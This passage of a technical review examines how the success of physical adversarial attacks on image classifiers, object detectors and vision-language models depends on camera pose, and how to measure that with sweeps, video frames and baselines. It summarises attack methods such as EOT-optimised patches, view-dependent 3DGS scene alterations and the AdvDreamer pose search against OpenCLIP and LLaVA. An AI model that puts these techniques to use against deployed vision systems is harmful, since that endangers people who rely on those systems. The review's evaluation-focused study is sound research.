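The test also favours the wide distribution. An error drawn uniformly between −w and w has a standard deviation of w/√3, so the box at r = 10% has standard deviations of 20.8 degrees in yaw, 3.5 in pitch and 8.1 in roll, almost the same as the spreads at λ = 0.01. The spreads at λ = 0 match boxes with r between about 2% and 6%, depending on the parameter. The larger boxes therefore test the λ = 0 attack outside the region it searched, but not the λ = 0.01 attack. Finding where the λ = 0.01 attack stops working would require errors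 larger than 10%.

As a baseline for this test, viewpoints drawn at random from the whole permitted range fooled ResNet-50 54.0% of the time and ViT-B/16 47.5% of the time. A photographer who ignored the intended pose but stayed within that range would therefore still succeed about half the time. Viewpoints drawn from ViewFool's distribution at λ = 0.01 fooled ResNet-50 about 35 percentage points more often than random ones.

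### The operational envelope of a patch

With a patch, the tester can remove the attack and render the same view again. Yuan and Zhang do this in AdvScene, which places a patch designed for one anchor view in a 3DGS reconstruction and renders it from other camera poses. They call the set of viewing conditions in which the patch succeeds its operational envelope:

E = { θ in Θ : S(θ) = 1 }

Θ is the set of conditions under study, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds under condition θ and 0 if it fails. Each condition has nine numbers. Yaw, pitch and roll turn the camera on the spot, while azimuth, elevation and distance move it relative to the object. The other three change the focal length and shift the image horizontally or vertically. A camera that points slightly to the left therefore has a different θ from one that is placed too far to the left, whereas yaw in ViewFool doesn't distinguish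 these two errors.

A detector may miss a traffic sign from a steep angle whether or not it has a patch on it. Yuan and Zhang therefore subtract the benign failures, meaning the errors that the model makes in the same views without the patch:

attack gain = ASR with the patch − ASR without the patch

If a detector misses a sign in 70% of the patched renders and 50% of the clean ones, the attack gain is 20 percentage points. The gain can't exceed the share of clean renders that the model gets right, here 50%. A low gain at a distant or oblique pose may mean either that the patch has stopped working or that the model was already failing without it. Reporting the failure rate on clean renders next to the gain would distinguish the two.

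Yuan and Zhang ran their sweeps on 59 scenes from CO3D, a dataset of everyday objects filmed from many sides, and on 28 driving scenes with traffic signs from the Waymo dataset. They tried 91 values of each of the nine numbers, with three noise variants per value, or 2,457 views per scene. They rendered each view with and without the patch.

These sweeps change one number at a time, so they show how far each can change when the camera is otherwise near the anchor view, but not how far several can change at once. A complete grid with 91 values in each of the nine dimensions would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ renders. ViewFool's test varies all six parameters together, but it gives a single success rate for each box and doesn't identify which parameter causes a failure.

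### Which camera errors weaken a patch

On CO3D, Yuan and Zhang tested patches that aim for a chosen label, patches that aim for any wrong label, and patches that hide an object from a detector. The patches with a chosen label worked over the narrowest range of camera poses. Their success was highest near the anchor view and fell as the camera turned left, right, up or down, moved around the object, or changed its distance. The attack gain of the other two kinds also fell as these changes grew.

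Roll had a weaker effect than the other changes. Rolling a camera rotates the picture but leaves the patch the same size and on the same part of the object, while moving around the object makes the patch narrower. Yuan and Zhang also rotated the anchor image by up to 20 degrees either way during optimisation, which may have made the patches less sensitive to roll. ViewFool's roll is probably a different motion, because Dong and colleagues fix it at 65 degrees when they test changes in position alone, which would be a strange default for rotating the picture.

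Shortening the focal length (zooming out) weakens the patch because it covers fewer pixels. Zooming in enlarges the patch and raises its success rate, until the effect levels off or the crop removes too much of the surroundings. The anchor view is therefore not always the best view for the attack, and an error that brings the camera closer could raise the success rate.

In the driving scenes, the attack gain was more uneven and fell faster. The signs are smaller and stand beside the road, and the anchor view is usually oblique, so moving the camera one way has a different effect from moving it the other way. For a small flat patch seen from 45 degrees off head-on, the cosine rule implies that moving 20 degrees towards head-on makes the patch look about 28% wider, while moving 20 degrees further away makes it look about 40% narrower. The car also passes the sign on one side only, which adds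 to the unevenness.

A single figure such as "tolerates 15 degrees" can't describe an asymmetric range. If the patch works up to 5 degrees on one side of the anchor and 25 degrees on the other, its average tolerance is 15 degrees, but it fails when the camera is 10 degrees off toward the narrower side.

The envelope also depends on the model. YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, which have different designs, showed different patterns of sensitivity in the same renders, so two detectors that both miss the sign from the anchor view may still react differently to the same camera error. Yuan and Zhang suggest that YOLOv8 depends more on local texture and RT-DETR more on context, but their sweeps don't test this explanation.

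Larger patches generally succeeded more often, but patches of every size became less effective at unfavourable distances and oblique angles. Round and square patches performed similarly. Changing the scene had a larger effect. When Yuan and Zhang put a patch made for an object in one scene on an object of the same category in another, the rate at which it produced the chosen label fell close to the rate without a patch. A pose tolerance measured in one room may therefore not apply in another, even for the same kind of object.

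### Which design choices widen the envelope

AdvScene also allows a direct test of expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises an attack over random variations in the view. Yuan and Zhang made patches with four strengths of EOT and swept the camera around each. They applied the variations to the flat anchor image instead of rendering the object from new poses. The distances in the last column follow from the scale range, since an object appears 1.25 times larger when the camera is at 0.8 times the original distance.

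| EOT setting | Variations per step | Rotation | Shift | Scale | Equivalent distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Anchor view only | None | None | None | 1 |
| Weak | 4 | ±5° | 3 pixels | 0.95–1.05 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Strong | 8 | ±20° | 12 pixels | 0.7–1.25 | 0.8–1.4 |
| Very strong | 16 | ±30° | 18 pixels | 0.6–1.4 | 0.7–1.7 |

Without EOT, the patches almost never succeeded across the sweep. Weak EOT helped slightly, and strong EOT made the patches work over a considerably wider range of distances and angles. Very strong EOT did about as well as strong EOT or slightly better near the anchor view, but had no consistent advantage. This fits the known drawback of widening the range of transformations in EOT.

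Each stronger setting of the four uses larger variations, samples more of them at every step, and changes the colours and image quality more. Comparing the settings therefore can't separate the benefit of larger variations from the benefit of more samples per step.

Yuan and Zhang then tested parts of EOT separately. Geometric changes alone (cropping, perspective, rotation, shifting and scaling) did almost as well as full EOT when the viewing angle varied, but full EOT held up better when the distance varied. Patches optimised only for blur, noise and compression, or only for lower camera resolution, had success rates close to zero under most conditions.

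They also varied three penalties in the patch's objective. The non-printability score penalises colours that are far from a palette of 30 printable ones, and changing its weight from 0 to 0.5 made no systematic difference. A higher weight on total variation, which penalises sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, gave modest improvements at some distances and angles, but the envelope kept a similar shape. The third penalty, on the overall strength of the pattern, also made little difference.

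The results for geometry are convincing because the sweep changes geometry directly. The results for blur and printability are weaker evidence about physical attacks. The renders involve no motion blur or printing, so resisting blur or using printable colours helps a patch little in this test. Either property could still determine whether the attack works in a photograph.

### Cameras that follow a path

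A camera on a drone or a car passes through a sequence of poses. *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) describes UNDREAM, a system that optimises textures for such sequences. UNDREAM renders the frames in Unreal Engine, a game engine that produces realistic scenes but can't calculate gradients. It then recreates each frame's camera and object in Mitsuba, a differentiable renderer, to calculate how to change the texture.

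The two programs use different axes, units and rotation conventions, so UNDREAM has to convert every pose. A mistake in the conversion would be a pose error, because the system would optimise the texture for a slightly different view from the one the detector receives. To check the conversion, users can give the object a plain white texture in Mitsuba and inspect the render.

In their test sequences, Phute and colleagues reduced a model's classification accuracy from 100% to 9.5% when the texture could take any colour. On one sphere they show, the texture changed significantly only in the region that faced the camera, so a camera on the other side would capture almost none of the adversarial pattern. They do not report a test with the camera off the path they used for optimisation.

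*ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to five camera paths, ten objects, nine kinds of weather and three detectors. Many earlier studies report the share of frames in which a detector misses the target. Phute and colleagues object that this measure assumes perfect detection without the attack. In 14 of the 100 configurations they sampled, the detector didn't find the object even with its original texture, so counting missed frames would have credited the attack with failures it didn't cause.

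They excluded those 14 configurations and scored the other 86 by mean average precision, which combines the share of targets a detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct. A reported box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. A score of 1 means perfect detection and 0 means none, so a lower score indicates a stronger attack. Unlike attack gain, the score doesn't subtract benign failures, so readers have to compare it with the score for the unaltered object.

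For each of the 100 configurations, Phute and colleagues optimised a texture and scored it under the same conditions, including the same camera path. They counted an attack as successful if the score fell below 0.5.

| Camera path | What the camera does | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Static, elevated | Stays above the object and looks down | 78% |
| Static, frontal | Stays in front at the object's height | 41% |
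| Tight orbit | Circles the object at about 5–10 m | 65% |
| Wide orbit | Circles the object at about 20–30 m | 45% |
| Flyover | Passes in a straight line at about 6–30 m | 20% |

The paper concludes that attacks become harder as the camera path becomes more complex. The flyover result supports this, but attacks succeeded less often with the stationary frontal camera than with either orbit. Each path has only about 17 scored configurations, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 12 points. The difference between 20% and 78% is too large to be chance, but the order of the middle three paths is uncertain.

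Each texture was optimised for its own path, so these rates measure how hard it is to cover a path known in advance, not what happens when the camera departs from it. A second experiment comes closer to testing that. Phute and colleagues optimised one car texture against the DETR detector, using views from the static elevated camera, then used the texture unchanged on the other paths. They also tested a random-noise texture and three published camouflage patterns: CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA. The table gives DETR's score in clear weather at noon.

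| Texture | Static, elevated | Static, frontal | Flyover | Tight orbit | Wide orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| CAMOU | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| FCA | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| RAUCA | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| ALLUDE | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

ALLUDE's texture hid the car completely from the camera position it was optimised for, and still worked fairly well from the front. On the three moving paths, it did no better than random noise. During the flyover, detection fell from 0.89 with the original paint to 0.78 with ALLUDE's texture and 0.64 with noise, so the drop to 0.78 is no evidence that the optimised pattern was still working. Any unusual texture may make the car harder to recognise from those angles.

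Attack gain would not reveal this problem, because it compares the attack with an unaltered object. A random pattern covering the same area is a stricter control, since it shows how much of the effect comes from the optimisation. Only RAUCA outperformed the random pattern on all three moving paths, and the margin was large only on the wide orbit. RAUCA was optimised against a different detector, YOLOv3, so its scores include any loss from the change of detector as well as viewpoint.

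The experiment covers one car and one detector, and the departures from the intended pose are very large. An orbit takes the camera to the opposite side of the car, where surfaces are visible that were never visible from the elevated camera. The scores also average over whole paths, so they can't show whether ALLUDE's texture stops working after 5 degrees or after 50, which someone placing a camera would need to know.

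### Attacks that appear only from chosen angles

Some digital attacks are designed to work only from certain camera poses. *ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) alters a 3DGS scene so that an object looks normal from most directions but different from others. For example, a car can look ordinary from the ground and like a patch of grass from above. This works because each blob in a 3DGS scene can have a different colour from each direction. The scene format stores these colours as spherical harmonics, which are smooth functions of the viewing direction.

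The attacker chooses a reference pose and an angle δ. The altered appearance should be visible from every camera pose within δ of the reference and from no others. The attacker renders about 25 views from inside this region, edits them with an image generator, and adjusts the blobs until the scene matches the edited images. At the same time, the attacker trains the scene to match its original appearance from outside the region. Without those outside views, the smooth colour functions would spread the change into neighbouring directions.

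The attacker therefore sets the pose tolerance in advance, although the attack doesn't succeed everywhere inside the region. Hull and colleagues count only views in which the detector had found the original object, so its ordinary misses don't count as successes. Across six detectors, the car that looked like grass escaped detection in 65% of those views, and the car that looked like road in 51%. The attack succeeded in 59% of views with a stop sign that looked like a clock, and in 40% with one that looked like a football. Success rates for individual detectors ranged from 11% to 100%.

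This attack targets software that loads the altered scene and renders images from it, for instance to train or test a robot's vision system. The victim's camera is virtual and has no placement error unless the software simulates one. Hull and colleagues don't cover printed objects or real photographs. Ordinary printed surfaces also don't change colour with viewing angle the way these blobs do, so the success rates don't carry over to physical objects.

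### The assumed error and the accuracy of the render

A sweep shows where an attack succeeds, but predicting how often it will succeed also requires q, the distribution of the camera's errors. The choice of q can change the predicted success rate as much as the choice of attack can. Suppose a patch on a roadside sign works at angles from −20 to +5 degrees relative to the anchor view. The table gives its success rate under five assumptions about the camera.

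| Error in the viewing angle | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Normal, centred on 0°, standard deviation 5° | 84% |
| Normal, centred on 0°, standard deviation 10° | 67% |
| Normal, centred on +5°, standard deviation 5° | 50% |
| Normal, centred on −5°, standard deviation 5° | 98% |
| Equally likely anywhere from −45° to +45° | 28% |

None of these experiments measured q. Dong and colleagues sampled errors uniformly from a box whose proportions came from the search range, Yuan and Zhang spaced their views along one dimension at a time, and Phute and colleagues chose paths to represent typical cameras. Averaging over any of these sets of views gives a success rate for that set. To estimate q, a tester could ask several people to place a camera at the same intended pose, recover the actual poses from their photographs, and render the attack from each one. This would also capture how errors in different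 parameters are correlated.

Even with the right distribution, the prediction's accuracy depends on the renders. A reconstruction is most reliable near the photographs used to build it, and a sweep may move the camera well away from them. If the render blurs at large errors, the patch may lose the fine detail it depends on, and the sweep will then show a narrower envelope than the physical patch has. Subtracting benign failures doesn't correct this, because the model may still recognise a blurred object when the patch's pattern is too blurred to work.

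Reconstruction flaws can also make an attack look more effective than it is. The drop in ViewFool's success between NeRF renders and exact images means that at least seven of the 100 synthetic objects fooled ResNet-50 only in the reconstruction. The fluctuation test used only NeRF renders, so it would count those objects as successes even with no camera error.

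## Physical tests that sample frames from a video

To allow for pose error, some experimenters film for a few seconds while moving the camera near the intended pose, then extract frames from the clip. Each frame comes from a slightly different pose, so the share of frames that the model gets wrong is a rough measure of how much pose error the attack tolerates. A clip includes the real object, lens and lighting, which a simulated pose sweep leaves out. However, the tester no longer controls the poses, and has to estimate each frame's pose afterwards to know how far it was from the intended one.

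### ViewFool's video test

Dong and colleagues tested ViewFool on eight real objects. They put white paper under each object to simplify the background and fitted a NeRF to 100 phone photographs. They then searched for adversarial viewpoints against ResNet-50 with the entropy term at λ = 0.01. They filmed a video around the centre of the resulting viewpoint distribution and extracted 100 frames. The table gives the share of frames that ResNet-50 misclassified.

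| Object | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Warplane 1 | 100% |
| Warplane 2 | 81% |
| Pineapple | 95% |
| School bus | 100% |
| Keyboard | 100% |
| Shoe | 100% |
| Orange | 0% |
| French loaf | 99% |

The mean is 84%, but only the second warplane had a rate near that. The attack worked on nearly every frame for six objects and on none for the orange.

Counting any wrong label as a success hides a difference between objects. ResNet-50 labelled the render of the school bus a harmonica with 99.6% confidence, and gave the same label to all four video frames that Dong and colleagues print, with confidences from 39% to 69%. For the warplane they show, it labelled the render a pinwheel, but the frames a chime, a go-kart and, twice, a mower. The warplane frames therefore don't reproduce the error that the search found in the render, perhaps because the classifier struggles with the plane from any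 viewpoint in that region.

Dong and colleagues don't show the orange or explain why the attack on it failed. An orange looks much the same from every side, so changing the viewpoint may have little effect on the image. Roundness can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-50 classified one of their synthetic objects, a Granny Smith apple, as a tennis ball in both the NeRF render and the exact image.

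The paper also doesn't report whether the render of the orange fooled the classifier. If it didn't, the search had found no adversarial viewpoint, and the result is not evidence about camera error. If it did, random camera error alone is an unlikely explanation, since a clip that moved around the intended pose should have included at least a few misclassified frames. A constant offset between the NeRF's coordinates and the room's, or a flaw in the reconstruction, would better explain a rate of exactly zero.

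Neither the main text nor the appendix gives the frames' poses, the camera's path, the clips' length or the interval between frames. The pineapple's 95% could therefore reflect a tolerance of 20 degrees if the camera swept widely, or only 2 degrees if it was held steady. Adding the video frames to the COLMAP reconstruction would have given their poses in the same coordinates as the intended pose.

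The appendix adds a test on a chair, a second keyboard, a street sign and a traffic light, this time without white paper. It shows only pictures and gives no success rates. The classifier labeled the traffic light's render a syringe, with 10% confidence, and the four photographs a canoe, a solar dish, a stretcher and a missile.

There is also no benign baseline. An adversarial viewpoint has no attack-free version at the same pose, because the pose is the attack. A tester could film the same object with the same movements around an ordinary viewpoint, or around poses chosen at random. The choice of baseline makes a large difference. If random viewpoints fooled ResNet-50 as often on these eight objects as on the synthetic ones (54%), the search would have raised the fooling rate by only about 30 percentage points.

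### What a hundred frames can support

Frames a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, so the classifier usually gets both right or both wrong. Suppose the outcomes of any two frames from one clip have a correlation of ρ. Then n frames carry as much information about the average success rate as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent frames.

| Correlation within a clip (ρ) | Independent frames that 100 frames are worth |
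|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |

If the correlation ρ between frames is 0.5, a tester would gain almost nothing by extracting 1,000 frames from the same clip, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ = 2.

Applying the usual analysis-of-variance formula to the eight success rates gives a ρ of about 0.8, because most of the variation is between objects rather than between frames of the same object. At that value, the 800 frames provide about as much information as ten independent ones. Excluding the orange lowers the estimate of ρ to about 0.13.

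This calculation is suited to estimating how well the attack would work on a new object. A study of only one object and one filming path could use a milder assumption, in which the correlation fades as frames get further apart. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring frames, 0.25 between frames two apart, and so on, 100 frames give about as much information as 33 independent ones.

Counting objects avoids the need to estimate ρ. For a success rate p among n objects, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true rate that works reasonably well in small samples, is

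( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

The tester first has to decide what share of frames makes an object a success.

| An object counts as a success if the attack fools | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of its frames | 7 of 8 | 53% to 98% |
| At least 90% of its frames | 6 of 8 | 41% to 93% |
| Every frame | 4 of 8 | 22% to 78% |

Treating the 800 frames as independent would give an interval of 82% to 87%, which is far too narrow. Even the wide intervals depend on the objects being a random sample of a larger group, but Dong and colleagues chose these eight themselves, and two of them are warplanes.

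### How the filming changes the result

The same attack can produce very different success rates depending on how the tester moves the camera. If an attack always works when the camera is within 5 degrees of the intended yaw and never works outside that range, its success rate is the share of sampled frames that fall within the range.

| How the tester films | Frames on which the attack works |
|---|---|
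| Steady sweep from −5° to +5° | 100% |
| Steady sweep from −10° to +10° | 50% |
| Steady sweep from −20° to +20° | 25% |
| Sweep from −10° to +10°, four times slower within 5° of the intended pose | 80% |

The last row is probably the most realistic, since a person trying to match a pose will slow down near it. Frames sampled at equal time intervals then over-represent the poses where the attack works best. A tester who knows each frame's pose can correct for this by choosing frames at equal steps of angle or distance.

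The sampling interval affects the range of camera poses the frames cover. A phone that records 30 frames a second produces 100 frames in 3.3 seconds, and the hand holding it may barely move in that time. Taking every tenth frame spreads a sample of 100 frames over 33 seconds, which usually gives more varied poses and lowers the correlation between frames. If the interval is too long, the sample can miss a narrow range of poses in which the attack behaves differently.

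Whatever the interval between sampled frames, a clip follows only one path through the six camera pose parameters. Circling an object at a fixed height and distance, for example, shows how the attack responds to yaw but almost nothing about how it responds to distance. Two clips along different paths are therefore more informative than one clip twice as long.

Moving the camera faster covers more poses but adds motion blur. Blur can raise the success rate when any wrong label counts as a success, because it makes the object harder to recognise. It can also smear a patch's pattern, which can lower the rate when the patch has to produce one chosen label. A tester can check for this by stopping the camera at a few points along the path and comparing sharp frames with blurred ones.

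Discarding frames also changes the measured error rate. Suppose a classifier errs on 90 of 120 extracted frames, a rate of 75%. If the tester removes 20 frames as too blurred or badly framed, and the classifier was right on all 20, the rate rises to 90%. The tester should therefore set the rules for removing frames before looking at the predictions, and report the number of frames removed.

### Errors that occur without an attack

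Classifiers' predictions also change between neighbouring frames of ordinary video. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) measured how often this happens in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*. They took a random anchor frame from each of 3,139 videos, along with up to ten frames on either side, or about 0.3 seconds in each direction. Four people compared each neighbour with its anchor and removed pairs with a wrong label or a noticeable change in motion, background or blur, keeping about 81% of the pairs.

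Shankar and colleagues then compared a classifier's accuracy on the anchor frames with its accuracy on the worst frame in each set. The original ResNet-50 in the table was trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of still photographs. The fine-tuned version was trained further on frames from the same kind of video as the test.

| Source of videos | ResNet-50 | Accuracy on anchor frames | Accuracy on worst frames |
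|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid | Original | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| ImageNet-Vid | Fine-tuned | 80.8% | 65.7% |
| YouTube-BB | Original | 57.0% | 43.8% |
| YouTube-BB | Fine-tuned | 91.4% | 82.0% |

Across the 45 classifiers tested, the median drop in accuracy was 16 points on one dataset and 10 on the other. Detectors were also unstable. The mean average precision of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, fell from 62.8 to 48.8 on the worst frames. Training on noisy, blurred or compressed images did little to help the classifiers, so compression artefacts are probably not the main cause.

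ViewFool's test also used ResNet-50, so natural errors of this kind could explain some of its misclassified frames, but not a 100% misclassification rate on an object that the classifier normally recognises. These errors matter more for weaker claims. If an attack counts as successful whenever the model misclassifies at least one frame in a clip, an ordinary video with no attack will often meet that standard.

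The accuracy drop on the worst frame is larger than the error a tester should expect on an average frame. Shankar and colleagues cite earlier work by Gu and others that used a less stringent measure and found that the best classifiers lost only about 3% accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. A benign baseline should use the same measure as the attack, so a tester who reports the share of fooled frames should also report the share of frames with errors in a clean video.

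In their review, removing frames raised one fine-tuned classifier's accuracy by 3 to 4 points on the anchor frames and by 5 to 6 points on the worst frames. The gap between the two shrank by 1.8 points on ImageNet-Vid and 1.1 on YouTube-BB. The reviewers followed written rules and settled disputed pairs by majority vote.

### Signs filmed from a moving car

Researchers sampled video frames to test physical attacks several years before ViewFool. In 2017, two groups tested altered stop signs from moving cars and reached opposite conclusions.

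Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, started with still photographs. They altered 100 images of stop signs to fool the YOLO detector, using three standard methods, and printed them on A4 paper. They photographed these prints and prints of the unaltered signs from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. In the table, the attack gain is the drop in detection rate compared with the unaltered signs.

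| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Gain at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Gain at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | – | 28% | – |
| Fast sign method | 57% | 8 points | 29% | −1 |
| Iterative method | 29% | 36 | 27% | 1 |
| L-BFGS method | 34% | 31 | 33% | −5 |

The iterative method had almost no effect at 1.5 m, where the detector missed just over 70% of the signs altered with it and 72% of the unaltered signs. The detector also missed just over 70% of the altered signs at the other distance, so without the row for unaltered signs, the method would appear to work equally well at both distances.

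Some patterns did not weaken as the camera moved back. Lu and colleagues also designed patterns against a traffic-sign classifier, using 30 other images, and these patterns were coarser. With the fast sign method, the detection rate for altered signs fell from 47% at 0.5 m to 7% at 1.5 m, while the rate for unaltered signs fell from 67% to 30%. Lu and colleagues conclude that a pattern works best at a particular distance, which depends on how fine its details are.

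For the drive-by test, they fixed poster-sized prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen, recording two frames a second. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it labelled a sign a sports ball in two frames and read it correctly in all the others. They attribute the misreadings to low resolution and the detector's natural error rate. The sampling was coarse for an attack that may work only over a short stretch of road, since a car at 20 miles per hour travels about 4.5 m between frames.

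All three methods alter a single digital image and make no allowance for changes in viewpoint. The experiment therefore shows that attacks designed for one view fail from most other views, but it does not test attacks designed for a range of views.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tested attacks of that second type. Like expectation over transformation, their method averages the loss over many views, including real photographs of signs from different distances and angles as well as artificially altered ones. They tested a full poster over the sign and a set of black and white stickers, both intended to make the classifier label the sign as a speed limit.

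The drive-by tests used a phone on a car to film the sign, starting about 250 feet (76 m) away and driving straight towards it at up to 20 miles per hour. The classifier was run on every tenth frame, and using every fifteenth instead did not significantly change the results. The baseline was two videos of an unaltered stop sign, which the classifier identified correctly in every sampled frame. The stationary tests used 15 combinations of distance and angle.

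| Attack | Classifier | Stationary success | Drive-by success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The drive-by figures probably come from a small number of frames. At a steady 20 miles per hour, the approach takes 8.5 seconds, which gives about 26 sampled frames if the phone records 30 frames a second. A rate of 84.8% would fit 28 successes in 33 frames. The frames all show one sign on one road, so they are correlated, as ViewFool's are.

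The sticker attack on GTSRB-CNN succeeded more often from the moving car than in the stationary tests, and the choice of poses may explain this. The three stationary failures were all at 15 or 45 degrees from head-on, while all seven head-on views succeeded. On a straight road, a car's camera views a sign from nearly head-on for most of the approach, so the drive-by test included few views from the angles at which the attack had failed. The success rate might have been lower on a curved road.

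Eykholt and colleagues also cropped every image by hand to match the clean images used to design the attack. This removes much of the effect of camera error, including changes in the sign's apparent size. With partly random crops that kept most of the sign in view, the rate for the chosen label averaged 70% against LISA-CNN and 60% against GTSRB-CNN. The rate for any wrong label was 90% and 100%, respectively.

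Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected mainly to the cropping in their 2017 reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the other group's videos without cropping, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues argue that a detector has to locate the sign and rarely draws its box accurately, so the pattern would also have to work at different positions within the box.

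The reply is good evidence that these signs didn't fool those detectors. It is weaker evidence about cropping, because Eykholt and colleagues had designed the signs against different models. A sign that fools one network often fails against another, even from the same viewpoint. Lu and colleagues said that no one had yet shown a physical attack on a detector, but they didn't claim that none could exist.

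Within months, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) presented such an attack in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. Their patterns fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN across video sequences, and the physical objects they made also worked. The patterns needed large, visible changes.

### When a system combines several frames

A self-driving car bases its decisions on multiple frames. Eykholt and colleagues expected such a car to classify every few frames and take a majority vote, and Lu and colleagues proposed a rolling vote as a defence. Voting amplifies whichever answer is more common. If an attack fools the classifier on each frame independently with a probability of 80%, it wins a vote over five frames 94% of the time, but at 40% per frame this drops to 32%. If the outcomes within the window are perfectly correlated, voting doesn't change the attack's success rate.

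Other systems accept an object only after several detections in a row, so the order of the attack's successes and failures matters as much as its success rate. If a tracker needs three consecutive detections and an attack hides the object in 80 of 100 frames, the tracker will still accept the object when any three of the other 20 frames are consecutive.

| Where the 20 successful detections fall | Does the tracker accept the object? |
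|---|---|
| Every fifth frame | Never |
| At random, with a 20% chance per frame | In about 47% of clips |
| All in one block | Always |

Pose error tends to make an attack fail in many consecutive frames, because a camera that leaves the region where the attack works stays outside it for a while. This gives a tracker time to find the object. An attack that succeeds in most frames can therefore still fail against a tracker if its failures all come from one stretch of the path. Lu and colleagues expected this to favour the defender on the road, because their attacks were weak at a distance and the car would detect the object correctly several times before it came close.

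*Weighted Average Precision* (2020), a study of attacks on self-driving cars, finds that object tracking makes attacks harder, but that carefully designed patterns that consistently fool the detector still succeed. Its proposed defence also uses neighbouring frames, raising an alarm when the detections in two of them are inconsistent. Natural errors like those Shankar and colleagues measured could presumably set off the same alarm.

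With little extra effort, a tester can publish the result for every frame in order, or at least the longest run of successes and the longest run of failures. Readers can then work out how the attack would do against a particular voting or tracking rule.

### Vision-language models

Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, carried out a larger video test on vision-language models, which take an image and text together and can describe the image or answer questions about it. Their method needs one photograph of an object where ViewFool needs about 100. It works as follows:

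1. Separate the object from its background and fill in the gap that it leaves.
2. Build a rough 3D model of the object from the single photograph, using a network trained for this purpose.
3. Turn, shift and rescale the model, then use an image generator to blend it back into the background.
4. Score each result on how poorly it matches the correct label and how natural it looks.
5. Move a Gaussian distribution over the six pose parameters towards the best-scoring results, and repeat from step 3.

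The naturalness score comes from a separate network that Ruan and colleagues trained on 120,000 rated images. The score makes the search less likely to select poses merely because the generator distorts the object there. The search converges in about 15 rounds and takes an average of 0.28 GPU hours per image.

For the physical test, Ruan and colleagues photographed 12 traffic and household objects in ordinary poses. They ran the search against OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text labels, then recreated the poses it found with the real objects while recording video, which gave 3,807 frames. They also asked another model, LLaVA-1.5, multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions about the object. The table gives each model's accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

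| Images | OpenCLIP | LLaVA-1.5, multiple choice | LLaVA-1.5, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 100% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Generated images at the adversarial pose | 0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Video frames of the recreated pose | 51.3% | 33.6% | 45.1% |

Every generated image fooled OpenCLIP, but only about 49% of the video frames did. Ruan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences between generated and real images and to fluctuations in the camera's parameters. They don't give the camera's pose for each frame, so the size of each effect is unknown.

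A digital experiment in the same paper allows a rough comparison. On 300 ImageNet photographs, a version of OpenCLIP scored 98.0% on the originals and 62.6% after random changes of pose. It scored 54.0% on poses drawn from the optimised distributions and 18.0% at the centres of those distributions. The physical result of 51.3% is close to the score for poses drawn from the optimised distributions, as one would expect if the person filming had strayed around the intended pose. It is also only 11 points below the score for random poses. The two experiments used different objects, so a direct comparison would need video of the same 12 objects in random poses.

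The attack weakened less against LLaVA-1.5 than against OpenCLIP from generated images to video, with LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rising by 9 points on multiple-choice questions and 20 on yes-or-no questions. The difference may arise because the search tuned the poses to OpenCLIP. Poses that cause OpenCLIP to fail only narrowly, or only because of a quirk in the generated image, would stop working in a photograph. Errors that also occur in a second model are more likely to come from the pose itself.

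The frame count warrants the same caution as ViewFool's. With a correlation of 0.5 between frames in the same clip, 3,807 frames of 12 objects are worth about 24 independent frames. The clips also can't all have been the same length, since 3,807 isn't divisible by 12. If Ruan and colleagues pooled the frames, objects filmed for longer count for more in the average. Reporting a separate success rate for each object would have avoided this and shown whether the attack worked in half the frames of every object or in every frame of half the objects.

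Newer work extends physical attacks to other kinds of model. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) covers vision-language models that run on local hardware (edge devices). *Across Viewpoints and Time* (2026) covers video-understanding models and world models, which predict how a scene will change, and looks for attacks that carry over from one camera path to another. When a model gives one answer for a whole clip, a tester can't calculate a success rate from individual frames and needs many clips along different paths to estimate it.

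## Comparing photographs and renders at the same pose

A matched-pose test compares a photograph with a render from the same pose. Any difference between them must come from reconstruction flaws, printing, lighting or the camera's sensor, not from camera placement.

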